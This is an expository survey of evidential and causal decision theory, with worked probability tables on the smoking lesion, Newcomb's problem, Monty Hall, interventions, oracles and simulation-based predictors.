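In the smoking lesion example, arrows run from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but not from smoking to cancer. The joint probability is the product P(gene) × P(smoke | gene) × P(cancer | gene). Half the population has the gene, and people smoke with probability 0.8 if they have it and 0.2 if they don't.

| State | Original probability | Conditioning on smoking | Intervening to make her smoke |
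|---|---|---|---|
| Gene, smokes | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 |
| No gene, smokes | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Gene, abstains | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| No gene, abstains | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Under intervention, a smoker is no more likely than anyone else to have the gene, so

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The calculation for do(don't smoke) is identical. Smoking is therefore worth 1 − 500 = −499 and abstaining is worth −500, so intervening favors smoking. Conditioning gave −739 for smoking and −260 for abstaining, which favors abstaining. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the version of CDT that works this way "interventionist decision theory".

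The graph also explains why the tickle defence works when it does. Suppose the gene causes the craving, and only the craving causes smoking. Pearl shows that once we know the values of X's parents, conditioning on X and intervening on X give the same probabilities for all other variables. Since the craving is smoking's only parent, a smoker who knows whether she has it gets the same chance of cancer either way, 0.80 with the craving and 0.20 without. Half the population has the craving, so the average chance is again 0.5.

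### Newcomb's problem with a common cause

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph with three variables. A hidden state s contains information about the agent that she can't get at. It has arrows to her act a and to the outcome e, and the act has an arrow to the outcome as well. The two theories differ in a single factor:

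EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(e | s, a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) × P(e | s, a).

In the standard case, the hidden state is the agent's disposition when the predictor examined her. Suppose that she is equally likely to have been disposed to take one box or both, that the predictor reads dispositions perfectly, and that people act as they are disposed to 90% of the time. The predictor is then right with probability R = 0.9 about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability that she was disposed to one-box, and therefore that the opaque box is full, to 0.9. Intervening on the act deletes P(act | disposition) and leaves the probability of each disposition at 0.5. The expected value is then $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, as under imaging.

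Everitt and colleagues think that decisions with this structure are fairly common, because the structure requires only a state that the act is evidence about but does not affect. Their examples include employers who predict whether an employee will be trustworthy and parents who predict what their children intend.

The do-operator deletes the only factor that contains the probability of the act. An agent who is certain to take both boxes can therefore evaluate do(one box), though she cannot condition on taking one. This seems to give CDT a limited advantage if Levi and Spohn are right that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their own acts. The advantage is limited because the agent still needs a value for P(s), which can depend on the probability of her act. In Death in Damascus, the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo depends on how likely he thinks he is to flee, and the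 do-operator does not determine that likelihood.

### A door forced open

In Monty Hall, the player's pick and the car's location each have an arrow into the door the host opens. The pick and the location start out independent and never influence each other, but they become correlated once we condition on the door. After the host opens Left, the car is behind Middle with probability 1/3 if the player picked Middle and 2/3 if she picked Right. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) credits Pearl and Dana Mackenzie with this account of why switching pays.

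A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a *collider*. Burns and Wieth (2004), in *The collider principle in causal reasoning*, tested the idea that people find Monty Hall hard because they do not see what a collider implies. Teaching people the principle helped them with a standard version of the puzzle, which gives the idea some support.

Now suppose that someone forces the left door open regardless of where the car is. This intervention deletes P(opens Left | pick, car) and leaves the probability that the car is behind each door at 1/3, so the fact that the door is open is no evidence about the car. Seeing what is behind the door does give the player evidence, which the model needs another variable to represent, with arrows from the opened door and the car. In the table, the player has picked Middle.

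| What the player takes into account | Car behind Left | Car behind Middle | Car behind Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual game: the host opens Left | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Usual game: and there is a goat behind it | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Forced door: Left is opened | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Forced door: and there is a goat behind it | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the usual game, seeing a goat adds no information beyond the host's choice of door, because the rules guarantee a goat. When Left is forced open, the goat is the only evidence, and it rules out Left without favouring either of the other doors.

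Forcing the host to open a particular door corresponds to the variant in which he slips on a banana peel. His fall doesn't depend on where the car is, so the graph has no arrow from the car to the door for an intervention to cut. Rosenthal in effect does the interventionist calculation. He takes it as given that the host falls against a particular door, and calculates the probability that it reveals a goat for each position of the car. This probability is 1 if the car is behind the player's door, 1 if it is behind the other closed door, and 0 if it is behind the opened door. For the usual game, he instead uses the probability that the host *chooses* that door.

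An intervention sets a variable independently of its usual causes, whether or not anyone intends it. The usual host also acts deliberately, but his opening a door is not an intervention, because his choice of door depends on where the car is.

A causal graph of the Monty Hall problem needs a variable for whether the opened door reveals a goat, even when the host opens a door at random. The blog post *The Monty Hall Paradox Through a Causal Lens* explains the random host by removing the arrow from the car's location to the door he opens, and infers that switching brings no benefit. The conclusion is correct, but removing the arrow alone gives a probability of 1/3 for each door, rather than 1/2 for each of the two unopened doors. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* avoids this problem by recording "the host opened door 2" and "the prize is not behind door 2" as separate observations.

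### One table, two graphs

Different causal graphs can produce the joint distribution from the imaging example, with R = 0.9 and both acts equally likely. One is the graph with a common cause. In another, the arrow runs from the act to the contents, because the agent hands in her choice and a clerk then fills the box accordingly, making a mistake one time in ten.

| Graph | Chance of a full box if she is made to take one | Chance of a full box if she is made to take both | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
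|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her disposition affects both act and contents | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Her act affects the contents | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A follower of CDT should take both boxes in the first row and one box in the second, but she cannot tell from the joint distribution which row she is in. A follower of EDT does not need to know, because in either row conditioning gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

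This clears up part of the difficulty with Wolpert and Benford's two games. Any joint distribution of choice and prediction factorises both ways by the definition of conditional probability, so a factorisation alone doesn't show what causes what. Everitt and colleagues make explicit that the factors must also follow the arrows of a causal graph, and that the do-operator is undefined until someone supplies the graph.

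It would not help to measure the agent's disposition and add it to the table. If the disposition influences both the act and the prediction, then the act and the prediction are independent given the disposition. They are also independent given the disposition if the act shapes the disposition and the disposition shapes the prediction. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and as *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* notes, correlations alone cannot tell them apart. (Colliders are easier to detect, because they leave the two causes independent until we condition on the effect.)

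The same thing happens with medical data. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* takes from Pearl the case of a drug whose takers recover 50% of the time, against 40% for everyone else. Yet the drug looks harmful in each sex taken separately:

| | Share who take the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Women | 25% | 20% | 30% |

Men take the drug more often than women and also recover more often. If sex influences both treatment and recovery, and half the patients are men, then P(recover | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Without the drug the probability is 0.5, so the doctor should advise against it. Suppose instead that the same numbers describe patients with low and high blood pressure *after* treatment, and that the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Now no arrow in the graph points into the drug, so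 its effect on recovery is the difference between the 50% recovery rate with the drug and the 40% rate without it, and the doctor should recommend it.

A causal theorist therefore cannot work out what to do from a table of probabilities alone. Pearl makes the general point that a probability function determines how to respond to every possible observation, but not how to respond to an action. Evidentialists may reply that this makes CDT the more demanding theory, and Vassend notes that they have tended to find causation metaphysically suspect. But an evidentialist doctor who wants the right answer has to decide whether to condition on the patient's group, and it is hard to see how she could do so without some view about what causes what.

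The causal graph for Newcomb's problem follows from the story, in which the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses. Sjölander says that this order makes it logically impossible for the act to affect the prediction. That seems too strong, since Price and Liu defend such an effect in at least one case, but most people read the problem as having no such effect.

### When conditioning and intervening agree

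Whether conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same result depends on how the causes of the act are connected to the outcome. A *path* is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable along a path blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, meaning that the arrows on either side of it both point into it. A collider blocks the path until we learn its value or the value of something it affects.

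Pearl proves that P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) if every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow *into* X is blocked. The remaining paths begin with an arrow from X to one of its effects, and intervening on X leaves those arrows in place.

| Conditioning on | What it tells us about | Path in through its causes | Same as intervening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rat eats arsenic | Its death | None | Yes |
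| The rat dies | The arsenic | Arsenic causes death | No |
| Smoking | Cancer | Through the gene | No |
| Smoking, with the craving known | Cancer | Through the gene, but blocked | Yes |
| The usual host opens Left | The car | The car affects his choice | No |
| A slipping host hits Left | The car | None | Yes |
| Taking one box | The contents | Through her disposition | No |
| Taking one box because an unpredictable coin said so | The contents | None | Yes |

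The last row shows why experimenters randomise. If a coin toss determines who takes the drug, nothing about the patients can influence both the treatment and the recovery, so the conditional probabilities give the drug's effect. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since influences along two open paths can happen to cancel.

### The do-operator as a form of imaging

Lewis's imaging and Pearl's do-operator come from different traditions, but Pearl shows in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* that they coincide under two conditions. Worlds that share the same history up to the act must count as equally similar, and equally similar worlds must receive probability in proportion to their prior probabilities.

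Let z be everything the act does not affect, and y everything it might. Setting X to x excludes the worlds where X has another value. For a given z, those worlds have a total probability of P(z) × (1 − P(x | z)). This goes to the worlds with the same z in which X = x, and the one with outcome y gets the fraction P(y | x, z). That world already had P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). Adding the two amounts gives

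P(z) × P(y | x, z),

which is the original product with the factor for the act deleted.

The graph determines which worlds count as most similar. In the common-cause graph, the contents of the box are not an effect of the act, so they belong to z and stay fixed. Horgan's backtracking rule instead holds fixed whether the predictor is right. That rule is correct for the careless clerk, whose mistakes are an error term that an intervention does not change. So when Horgan and his critics disagree about similarity, they are disagreeing about which graph to use.

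Pearl thinks the graph is the more basic of the two. In a passage that *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes, he says that similarities may be read into the do-operator "as an afterthought". The paper agrees that theories of similarity are full of difficulties, but warns against using do( ) both for an operation on a model and for an action in the world. We can work out from the equations what follows from replacing a mechanism, but not whether a particular person, acting in a particular way, has replaced it.

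Imaging applies more widely than the do-operator, which has no meaning for an instruction such as "do x₂ or x₃". Pearl imagines diners who regret their meal and wish they had told the taxi driver to take them to either of the other two restaurants in town. Without instructions, drivers choose the bad restaurant 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, so imaging gives the other two equal chances. But suppose that a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, while the rest never do and split their trips between the first two. If the first is forbidden, the other drivers will presumably go to the second, so its chance is 90%, not the 50% that imaging gives. Pearl concludes that the do-operator rightly gives no answer here, since the answer depends on how the driver would carry out the instruction. The same caution applies when an agent with three options asks what would happen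 if she did *not* do the first.

### EDT and CDT as structural equations

Sjölander complains that decision theorists usually treat causal graphs as informal sketches, and gives definitions of both theories in structural equations. In the lesion example, let G be the gene, A smoking, Y cancer and U utility, with an error term ε for each:

G := f(ε_G)

A := f(G, ε_A)

Y := f(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f(A, Y, ε_U)

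Each equation has its own function f. Sjölander includes A in the equation for Y to allow for the possibility that smoking causes cancer, but in our version that function does not depend on A. An "agent" is one complete set of values for the error terms, and the distribution of the error terms describes the population. Let U(a) be the utility an agent would get if we deleted the equation for A and replaced A with a in the other equations.

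Sjölander then adds two variables, D for the decision theory the agent follows and M for her own model of the world, which may be mistaken. If her model is m, the theories are these:

EDT: A := the act a with the highest E(U | A = a; m)

CDT: A := the act a with the highest E(U(a); m)

Here E stands for the expected value according to her model.

For Newcomb's problem, let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecast "both" and 0 otherwise. With the standard amounts, the equation for utility is

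U := 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y).

No arrow joins A and Y in either direction. Changing A from 0 to 1 while Y keeps its value always adds $1,000, so CDT takes both boxes. The prediction does depend on other facts about the agent, among them her decision theory, and these correlate A with Y strongly enough for EDT to take one. (The arrow from D to Y becomes important when Sjölander compares how well the followers of each theory do.)

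Both definitions use averages over a population, which may not suit an agent who knows that she is unusual. Sjölander therefore proposes a "personal decision theory", which maximises the agent's expectation of her own U(a). He argues that evidential and causal utility then no longer differ for an agent with a correct model of herself, because she would get the same utility from an act whether she chose it or someone imposed it. He is right, but a correct model in his sense leaves nothing uncertain, including what is in the opaque box, so an agent who had one would not be facing Newcomb's problem.

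Writing the theories as equations for A shows that if an agent follows EDT or CDT, her theory and her model fully determine her act, so the gene can make her smoke only by changing one of them. If the gene changes neither, smokers in a population of such agents would be no more likely than anyone else to have it. The correlation in the lesion story then has to come from people who choose in some other way. If everyone followed EDT with an accurate model, everyone would do the same thing, and the expected utility conditional on the other act would be undefined.

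Sjölander notes that the EDT line looks slightly circular, since the act depends on E(U | A = a), which itself depends on how people act. He answers that the agent's model exists before she acts and helps to cause the act, so the model shapes the statistics. CDT has no such circularity, but oddly, it evaluates an act by deleting the equation for A, which for an agent who follows CDT is CDT itself.

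## Is a choice an intervention?

Deleting the equation for an act makes sense if choosing overrides the act's usual causes. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek suggest that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether choosing does this. They argue that both camps can use Jeffrey's formula, as long as each is clear about which event it conditions on. A follower of EDT conditions on the act, while a follower of CDT conditions on a separate event, an intervention that brings the act about.

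### One formula, two events

The proposal adds an intervention variable to the common-cause graph for Newcomb's problem, with an arrow into the agent's act and no arrows into itself. When this variable is off, her disposition governs the act as usual. When it is on, the variable alone determines which boxes she takes.

The *causal Markov condition* is an axiom of causal modelling. As Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices*, it implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or we have conditioned on something they both affect. None of these connects the intervention to the contents of the box, so the intervention is not evidence about the contents. With R = 0.9 and both dispositions equally likely, the box is full with probability 0.9 given an ordinary act of one-boxing, but only 0.5 given an intervention to take one box.

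| What she takes her choice to be | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| An event with the usual causes | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| An intervention | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both rows come from Jeffrey's formula. This is possible because, as Huber shows in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, the probabilities after an intervention in a causal model without loops are themselves conditional probabilities. Glymour and Meek concluded that the two camps disagree about the causal processes involved in deciding, not about the principles of rational choice.

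The predictor's record makes the second row hard to believe. If people intervened whenever they chose, their choices would be uncorrelated with the predictions. An agent who knows that R is 0.9 has good evidence that people in her position don't intervene, and no reason to think she is an exception. Stern suggests that the two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She should then disregard the possibilities in which she is not intervening, however likely they are. This reply is consistent, but it requires her to base her choice on a situation she is nearly certain she isn't in.

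She might instead take her uncertainty into account. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that an agent can reasonably be unsure whether she is intervening, while Glymour and Meek advise only agents who think they are and agents who think they aren't. Suppose she gives probability c to intervening, whichever act she performs. Averaging the two cases gives

P(full | one box) = 0.5c + 0.9(1 − c)

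P(full | both boxes) = 0.5c + 0.1(1 − c).

The gap is 0.8(1 − c), which is more than 0.001 when c is below 0.99875. On this simple average, a small doubt about whether she is intervening is enough to make her take one box.

Stern adds that agents can fail to intervene in different ways. A gene that compels people to smoke and a gene that inclines them to smoke both prevent smoking from being an intervention, but smoking is stronger evidence of the compelling gene. Stern concludes that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework does not work, and instead generalises his own theory.

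### What would do the intervening?

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz objects that there may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines her choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its evidence about her disposition is imperfect. No other cause acts on her choice, so nothing could break its connection with the disposition, but she still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and that a decision theory should not presuppose libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine.

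In his next case, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box or both, whatever her disposition. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of her disposition and determine her act. But she has no control over them, and her beliefs and desires do not affect them, so it would be absurd to evaluate one-boxing by asking how good it would be to have a muscle spasm.

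A causal theorist can avoid both objections by following Pearl and treating do(one box) as a way of supposing the act, not as an event that might occur. She can then delete the equation for the act without believing that anything in the world has cut the act off from its usual causes. But she is then no longer conditioning on an event, so she has to give up the idea that she and the evidentialist use the same formula.

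Schwarz credits his remaining objection to Stern. An agent may be uncertain about the chances themselves, and then the causal Markov condition does not guarantee independence in her own beliefs. Suppose she is sure that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and is equally confident in two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she will intervene to smoke and the chance that she will get cancer are both 0.9. On the second, they are both 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis, and her probability of cancer is 0.5. But if she intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her probability of cancer rises to

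0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she intervenes not to smoke, it falls to 0.18. Conditioning on interventions would therefore lead her not to smoke, based on a correlation that is not real under either hypothesis.

Stern gives a more everyday example of the same effect. One forecaster puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and another puts both at 0.4. You know that one is right, but not which. If you see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. You can accept this without thinking that the weather in one city is causally connected to the air in the other.

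### Stern's interventionist decision theory

Stern's first remedy was to take the uncertainty about causal models outside the conditional probability. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a variant of Lewis's theory in which the dependency hypotheses are causal models. In Schwarz's notation, slightly adapted, the value of an act a is

U(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(o | do(a), K) × u(o),

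where the first sum runs over the causal models K and the second over the outcomes o. The weight on each model is P(K), as in Lewis's theory, so what the act reveals about which model is true has no effect. In the smoking example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts, and the agent may smoke.

The theory is also meant to answer Joyce's objection that Lewis's version of CDT does not apply to the "small world" decisions people actually face, in which they consider only a few features of their situation. A causal model can be as small as the decision requires.

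Schwarz thinks the theory removes the correlation twice, once by using P(K) and once by using do(a). For Newcomb's problem, he suggests two models with the same graph, one in which the opaque box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty. Conditioning on one-boxing can't change a probability of 1 or 0, so the agent can condition on the ordinary act within each model and still favor two-boxing. Interventions would then be redundant, and the result would be more or less Lewis's theory with causal models as its dependency hypotheses.

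In a follow-up, *IDT again*, Schwarz reports that a conversation with Stern convinced him that "things are not so easy". One difficulty is that a model may leave the contents of the box to chance. In a model that gives each disposition probability 0.5, conditioning on ordinary one-boxing raises the probability of a full box to 0.9 again. The do-operator is redundant only if every model fixes whatever the act is evidence about but cannot affect. Lewis ensured this by requiring dependency hypotheses to be complete, but their completeness also made them awkward for small worlds.

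In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to defend Glymour and Meek's original idea by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. He suggests that immediately before such a choice, each option must have the same chance. If both hypotheses in the smoking example give her a 0.5 chance of intervening to smoke, her choice is not evidence for either, and her probability of cancer stays at 0.5. This calculation only requires the two hypotheses to agree on the chance, whatever it is. Stern recognises that upbringing, genes and personality seem to incline people towards some options before they choose. He leaves open whether the restriction is true, and recommends it mainly for the problems it would solve.

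### News from the future

Conditioning on an intervention can also mislead an agent who has evidence about the effects of her choice. Stern calls such choices "exotic". In his example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition can cause this, and the baby's prognosis is better if smoking is the cause. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant, and it would not affect the baby's genes. But birthweight is a collider and she has conditioned on it, so smoking would be evidence that the baby does not have the genetic condition, even if her decision to smoke were an intervention. Jeffrey's formula could therefore rank taking up smoking above not smoking.

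Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended Glymour and Meek's approach to crystal balls and time travellers. His rule is one of three that differ in how they combine foreknowledge with the supposition of an act:

- Hitchcock's rule intervenes on the act first and then conditions on everything the agent knows.
- Orthodox CDT, which Gallow defends in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), conditions on everything she knows and then supposes the act.
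- Stern's later rule, from 2021, conditions on her ordinary evidence and then intervenes on both the act and whatever the oracle has revealed.

The order matters if she has foreknowledge, but not if her evidence concerns only things the act does not affect, because intervening on the act then leaves the probability of that evidence unchanged.

Gallow tests the rules on a case from John Roberts. On Christmas Eve, a boy and his sister each have a wrapped gift from Santa. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The boy must put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts, and an oracle tells him that he will choose the gift with the toy. He cares only about getting the toy for himself, which we can value at 1. Before the oracle spoke, he thought the four combinations of toy and sticker equally likely. The last two columns suppose that he puts the sticker on his own gift.

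| State | Before the oracle | Condition, then suppose the act | Intervene on the act, then condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy in his gift, sticker on his | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Toy in his gift, sticker on hers | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy in her gift, sticker on his | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toy in her gift, sticker on hers | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Under orthodox CDT, the oracle's message first leaves the first and last rows with probability 1/2 each. When we then suppose that he stickers his own gift, the last row's probability moves to the third row, because the sticker does not affect where the toy is. Under Hitchcock's rule, the intervention first gives the first and third rows probability 1/2 each, and the oracle's message then rules out the third. The same steps apply to his sister's gift.

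| Rule | Value of stickering his own gift | Value of stickering hers |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 | 0 |
| Hitchcock | 1 | 0 |
| Orthodox CDT | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stern | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Applying Stern's rule here is a little strained. It requires the boy to set "the stickered gift has the toy" by an intervention, as if that could be true whatever Santa packed. If we allow this, the oracle's message carries no information about Santa, and the two options tie.

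Gallow sides with orthodox CDT, arguing that the boy controls what he has reason to believe about the toy but not where it is. To illustrate this, Gallow asks us to imagine that the boy's sister is deciding and that we can see inside both gifts. Whatever we saw, it would look pointless for her to pay $90 for permission to put the sticker on her own gift.

The example also undermines Glymour and Meek's diagnosis, because EDT and CDT disagree about where to put the sticker even if we stipulate that placing it is an intervention. Gallow infers that the disagreement is about norms after all, and the inference looks sound unless one refuses to count cases with oracles. Stern allows that someone might dismiss such cases as too unrealistic to matter much, but the problem of uncertain chances would remain.

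Stern and Gallow also disagree about a case in which smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a would-be smoker that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she should smoke, since she already knows the bad news. Gallow replies that she does not know that her lungs will blacken *whatever she does*. He adds an assumption missing from Stern's version, that nothing else is likely to blacken them, so she should begin to doubt the oracle as she decides not to smoke. But he has a simpler case against Stern's rule. An oracle tells someone who can take either $1 or $100 that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If Stern's rule treats that as fixed whichever amount she takes, it permits her to take the $1.

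Orthodox CDT needs a careful account of supposition here too. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells the agent that it will land tails. Lewis's formula uses the chances to work out what would happen, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and CDT recommends a bet the agent knows she will lose. Gallow blames the account of supposition. The result of the toss doesn't depend on whether she bets, so supposing that she bets should leave it unchanged, which makes the bet worth −$50.

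In other cases, foreknowledge produces the same instability as Death in Damascus. An agent must flip either a black coin or a white one, and an oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. The black coin is biased two to one towards heads, and if she flips it she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. No money depends on the white coin. If she is going to flip black, she will lose $90 by doing so. If she is going to flip white, the oracle's message is about the white coin, and flipping black instead would be worth $30 on average. So if she thinks she will flip black with probability x, CDT values flipping black at 30 − 120x dollars. It recommends black when x is below 1/4 and white when x is above 1/4, and so advises against whichever coin she is confident she will flip. Gallow thinks this is a real defect in CDT, but not one that foreknowledge creates.

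### Deciding before the prediction

Wolfgang Spohn used to defend two-boxing, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* he argues that CDT recommends one-boxing, even without information from the future, once the agent represents her own decision properly. An ordinary decision model contains her options and their results. Spohn's "reflexive" model also contains the decision situation itself, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her to act. He applies the same approach to the toxin puzzle, in which someone earns a reward for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not she later drinks it.

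In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision situation has arrows to both her act and the prediction. If deciding means settling that earlier state, and not just how she moves her hand, then her decision affects what the predictor puts in the box. As Neal describes the position, the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never heard of the problem, because thinking about it later only reveals a view she already held. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* replies to Spohn with a different argument for one-boxing, based on a causal model that also includes non-causal knowledge.

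Neal objects that people can reconsider their view after the boxes are filled and reach the opposite conclusion. The objection is a good one when applied to ordinary people with paper and pencil, who may come across an argument they had no settled view about. It is weaker if the predictor can also foresee the reconsideration. Neal's own account of such a predictor also leads to one-boxing, but for a different reason.

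### How the predictor works

Neal thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. A feasible predictor could sort people into categories and forecast the choice that has been more common in each. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet, where a predictor with access to church or library records is right 80% of the time. The predictor's data are the choices of earlier participants. The background they share with the person now deciding influences both their choices and hers. In the causal graph, no arrow leads from her choice to what is in the box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

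This argument does not require her choice to be free of ordinary causes. Neal describes a version of the smoking lesion in which everyone wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, and the lesion makes people smoke by inclining them towards a decision rule that recommends it. Since everyone wants to smoke, the tickle defence cannot rely on a craving that reveals the lesion. Neal still thinks smoking is right, because the correlation only reflects the agent's uncertainty about a common cause.

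To carry that intuition over to Newcomb's problem, he proposes an "impersonal" version. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, and fills the opaque box if most people in the population would take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first think these equally likely. A typical participant who takes one box should then believe that the share is 80%, and the box therefore full, with probability

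(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore recommends one box. But either everyone in the population finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The "why aincha rich?" argument therefore has no support within a single population, although a population of mostly one-boxers does better than one of mostly two-boxers.

Neal then reasons that if the agent knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the forecast, two-boxing would clearly be right, so it must also be right when she doesn't know. Ahmed rejects this inference. The agent's choice is evidence about the box's contents only until she learns the causes, so an evidentialist can say that she faces two different problems. Neal's examples make the causal answer more intuitive, but they don't show that Ahmed's position is inconsistent.

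Neal argues, however, that a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, since a stray memory or a broken pencil could change her decision. On a *functionalist* view, having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious. A participant who knew how the predictor worked could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the real box.

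Assume that in either case she wants the real person to get the money. The table gives the real person's payoff.

| | She is real, simulation takes one | She is real, simulation takes both | She is simulated, real person takes one | She is simulated, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
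| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. If she is equally likely to be either, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500,

whatever the predictor's accuracy. In fact, CDT favours one box as soon as her probability of being the simulation exceeds 1/1001. EDT also takes one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R. This is about twice as large when R is near 1, because it counts the other copy's likely choice as well.

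The causal graph now contains a simulated choice and a real choice, and only the simulated one has an arrow to the contents of the box. An intervention on "my choice" sets one of the two, and she does not know which.

| How the predictor works | What determines the contents | Can her choice affect them? | CDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | Other people's past choices | No | Both boxes |
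| Examining her disposition | Her earlier state | No | Both boxes |
| Simulating her thoughts | The simulated choice | Yes, if she is the simulation | One box |

Neal's argument depends on some large assumptions. If a simulation of the chooser would not care about the real person, it has nothing at stake, so the chooser should act as if she were real, and CDT again recommends two-boxing. One might also object that this is not Newcomb's problem, since she cannot be sure the boxes have already been filled. Neal accepts that anyone who raises this objection should conclude that Newcomb's problem is impossible with near-perfect prediction. It is also unclear whether anyone could measure a brain accurately enough to simulate it. A predictor could copy a program on an ordinary digital computer exactly, but Neal treats the program's decision as a separate question, partly because two identical runs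 might amount to one conscious being or two.

If the simulations are imperfect, the predictor might run three of them and go by the majority. A participant then has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, in which case her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability p, the expected cost and benefit balance when

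1/4 × 1,000 = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000.

The stable solution is p ≈ 0.99983. Randomising in this way has an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal thinks the eight cents are enough to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always make the same choice.

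## Setting the act, the policy or the decision procedure

Neal's participant cannot tell whether "my choice" refers to a simulated choice or a real one. Even without simulations, an agent who has decided whether to condition or intervene must still decide which variable to do it on. She can suppose that she performs a particular act, that she has a particular *policy* (a rule that gives an act for each thing she might observe), or that her decision procedure has a particular output wherever it runs. Two people who agree on the operation can still disagree about Newcomb's problem if they apply it to different variables.

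### A node for every rule

In an ordinary causal graph, each variable has a probability rule, but the rules are not variables themselves, so one cannot condition or intervene on them. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a node for each rule, with an arrow into the variable it governs, and call the result a *mechanised* causal graph. The value of the rule node fixes how that variable depends on its other parents. When the agent makes only one decision, the rule node for her act is her policy.

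Rule nodes can influence one another. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the rule for the prediction, because the prediction depends on how she is inclined to choose. The policy node replaces the hidden disposition in the common-cause graph.

Suppose she is equally likely to have either policy, she always acts on the one she has, and the predictor reads her policy correctly with probability R = 0.9. Each cell gives the value of one-boxing, then the value of two-boxing.

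| | The act | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on | $900,000, $101,000 | $900,000, $101,000 |
| Intervening on | $500,000, $501,000 | $900,000, $101,000 |

Intervening on the agent's act cuts the arrow from her policy to the act, but intervening on her policy keeps the arrows that start there, including the one to the forecast. An agent can therefore use intervention, as causal decision theorists do, and still take one box.

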